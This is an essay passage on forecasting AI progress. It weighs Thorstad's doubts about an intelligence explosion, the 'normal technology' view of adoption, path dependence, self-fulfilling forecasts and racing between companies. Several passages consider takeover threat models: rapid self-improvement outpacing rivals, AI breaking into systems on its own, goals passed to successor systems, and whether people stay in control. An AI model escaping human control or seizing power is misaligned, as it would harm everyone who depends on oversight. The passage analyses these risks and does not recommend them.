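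Thorstad gives several reasons to expect a similar slowdown in AI. Ideas get harder to find, as they have in medicine, where a billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chips can't shrink forever, because their parts are already only about ten atoms wide. A single bottleneck can also slow a whole process. If nine tenths of a program's work became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the program would run only ten times faster.

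If AI made research ten times faster and then stopped speeding it up, people would still get a century of discoveries in a decade. Thorstad's argument counts against an explosion that continues for many orders of magnitude, but society could change drastically with much less than that.

He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but it would be strange to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear growth in players' ratings.

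But whether progress is linear depends on the scale. On the chess rating scale, a player who leads by 400 points should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player who leads by 800 should score about a hundred. If every doubling of computing power adds 50 rating points, eight doublings would turn an even match into a ten-to-one match, and another eight would make it a hundred to one. The odds grow exponentially with the number of doublings, while the rating rises linearly. The odds may be the more useful measure of whether people could compete with an AI.

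Thorstad is more convincing about the evidence on the other side. Chalmers supported his assumption that design ability keeps pace with intelligence by contrasting Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who did not. As Thorstad says, this is a single example from the very beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. In reply to the AI researcher Drew McDermott, Chalmers stipulated that each generation of machines improves on the last by at least some fixed amount. That rules out gains that shrink towards nothing within the argument, but Thorstad doubts that real machines would behave this way.

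METR's finding that AI helped speed up Anthropic's progress is better evidence than the example of Turing, because it concerns AI systems helping to build AI systems. But it covers about a year at one company, so it can't show that the acceleration would continue through many generations.

A long future answers part of Thorstad's objection. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take about 350 years to grow a thousandfold, so even slow growth could eventually produce something far beyond us if it didn't reach a limit first. But forecasts of a sudden takeover depend on fast growth, and waiting longer can't make fast growth more likely. If one company's AI improves enormously within weeks, nobody else may have time to respond, whereas over a century rivals can catch up, governments can pass laws, and researchers can learn from earlier systems.

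### How fast could society change?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning those methods into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt the products. They argue that adoption sets the pace of social change, because organisations need time to reorganise their work, train people and decide what they can trust a machine to do. Regulation and the need for testing slow adoption further in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to change the economy over decades, with people remaining in control.

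Narayanan and Kapoor regard electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. A person could accept their whole argument and still think AI will eventually change society as much as the industrial revolution did, since factories and railways also spread gradually. Over two or three centuries, a delay of forty years makes little difference to how much society changes.

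Their argument is less reassuring about dangers that don't depend on adoption. An AI that could break into computer systems on its own might do serious damage before any hospital or bank decided to buy it. AI might also speed up its own adoption by helping to write software and redesign workplaces, or by running new companies that have no established routines to change.

Sarma and colleagues describe a similar position, which they call the economic skeptic's. AI may advance quickly in the laboratory while barriers to deployment keep the economy changing slowly. They note that the economy might also change a great deal without any dramatic jump in what AI can do, if businesses adopted modest improvements very quickly. So even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would leave much of its effect on society uncertain.

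### When early choices matter

Some processes end up in the same place however they begin. Others are *path dependent*, meaning that how they begin determines where they end up. A bag of coloured balls shows how small the difference between the two kinds can be.

A bag holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. After thousands of draws the proportion of red balls will have settled, but it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, because a few early reds make red more likely on every later draw. If the added ball is always the opposite colour instead, the proportion of red will approach 50 per cent no matter what happens at the start.

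In the second version, the proportion is easier to predict after ten thousand draws than after three, but in the first version it is harder. After one draw in the first version, red must have either a third or two thirds of the balls, but after thousands it could have almost any share. You can make a good prediction only once the important draws have happened. If 70 of the 102 balls are red after the first hundred draws, red will probably end up with between 60 and 78 per cent.

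Melting ice is like the second version, and the side of the road people drive on is more like the first. Anyone could have predicted that a country with a lot of traffic would need a rule, but not which side it would choose, and switching is now so expensive that countries rarely do it.

Forecasts about AI contain both kinds of question. It may be fairly predictable that companies will use machines that do the same work for less money. It is much harder to predict who will control those machines, or what goals developers will give the first systems that can design their own successors. If those systems pass on their goals, or if one government uses them to remove all its rivals, decisions that a few people make in the 2030s could still matter in the year 3000. Someone living in 2050 might then predict the year 3000 quite well, but we can't, because nobody has made those decisions yet.

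### Forecasts that change what happens

People react to forecasts about AI, whereas ice melts whether or not anyone predicts it. The best-known example of such a reaction in computing is Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly companies were fitting more components onto chips. The industry then used it to plan research and investment, as Sarma and colleagues describe. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't match the predicted pace.

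A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Shariatmadari lists Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, among the catastrophes that never happened. But warnings about it led programmers to spend years fixing old software, so the lack of a disaster doesn't show the warnings were foolish. If governments banned superhuman AI because of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and everyone survived, that wouldn't show the book was wrong either.

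In 1993 Vinge argued that people would race to build superhuman machines because the advantage of being first would be so great. Fisher and Severini go further, arguing that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote in 2021 that technological progress would soon produce an "unstoppable" future. A company that believes this has little reason to hold back, since it expects someone else to build AGI if it doesn't.

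Yudkowsky's career fits this account well. Thorstad recounts that he founded the organisation that became MIRI to bring the singularity about sooner. He later changed his mind and began warning people about AI, but Understanding AI says that he helped some of the leading AI companies get started. Taking AI seriously enough to fear it may also lead people to build it.

Belief in inevitability can't fully explain why companies race to build AGI, though, because a company can have reason to race without thinking AGI is certain. A 10 per cent chance of controlling the most valuable technology in history might be enough, and companies can make money from AI that falls far short of AGI.

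The 2026 calls to slow down are evidence that the people closest to AI don't regard its pace as fixed. When Amodei called for a slowdown, rival companies supported him, although each could hope to gain by getting ahead. The call would have been pointless if these companies had believed that nothing could affect the pace. But Amodei asked them to slow down together, which suggests that Vinge was right about competition, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind. President Trump's opposition also shows how hard it would be to turn these calls into an agreement that everyone keeps.

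Yudkowsky once doubted that any reasonable law could delay AI for very long on a planet already full of computers, as he told Horgan in the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. But the most advanced systems now need huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find and regulate than ordinary computers. Governments therefore have more control over when transformative AI arrives than he expected, at least until more efficient methods make those data centres unnecessary.

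A slower pace would change the date, and it might also change the outcome. Five extra years could give researchers time to make AI safer, or give a dictatorship time to catch up. Forecasting either the date or the outcome therefore requires forecasting politics as well as technology.

### What a longer future adds

A long future justifies more confidence in a prediction that many paths would eventually make true. One such prediction is that if machines can do a job better and more cheaply than people, most organisations that want the job done will use machines. This doesn't depend on which company succeeds first, and war, regulation or habit might delay it for decades without preventing it over several centuries. There will be exceptions, since people may always prefer to watch human footballers.

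A long time horizon also makes it easier to predict that something will happen at least once, if the chance doesn't shrink too quickly. For example, if AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills a million people, such an accident would be unlikely in the next decade but more likely than not within a thousand years.

For the same reason, a long future counts against predictions that things will stay a certain way. "People will always remain in control of AI" is a claim about every future year, just like "nobody will ever build transformative AI". People might still remain in control if they found a way to make their control permanent, but then the reason to believe the prediction would be that method, not the number of safe years so far.

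A longer time span adds very little support to the prediction that everyone will die. Yudkowsky and Soares make that prediction about AI built with methods like the present ones. More time gives people more chances to build such an AI, but also more time to invent better methods and learn how to control the result. If nobody builds a superhuman AI until 2300, an argument about the techniques of 2025 will be little help in predicting what happens next.
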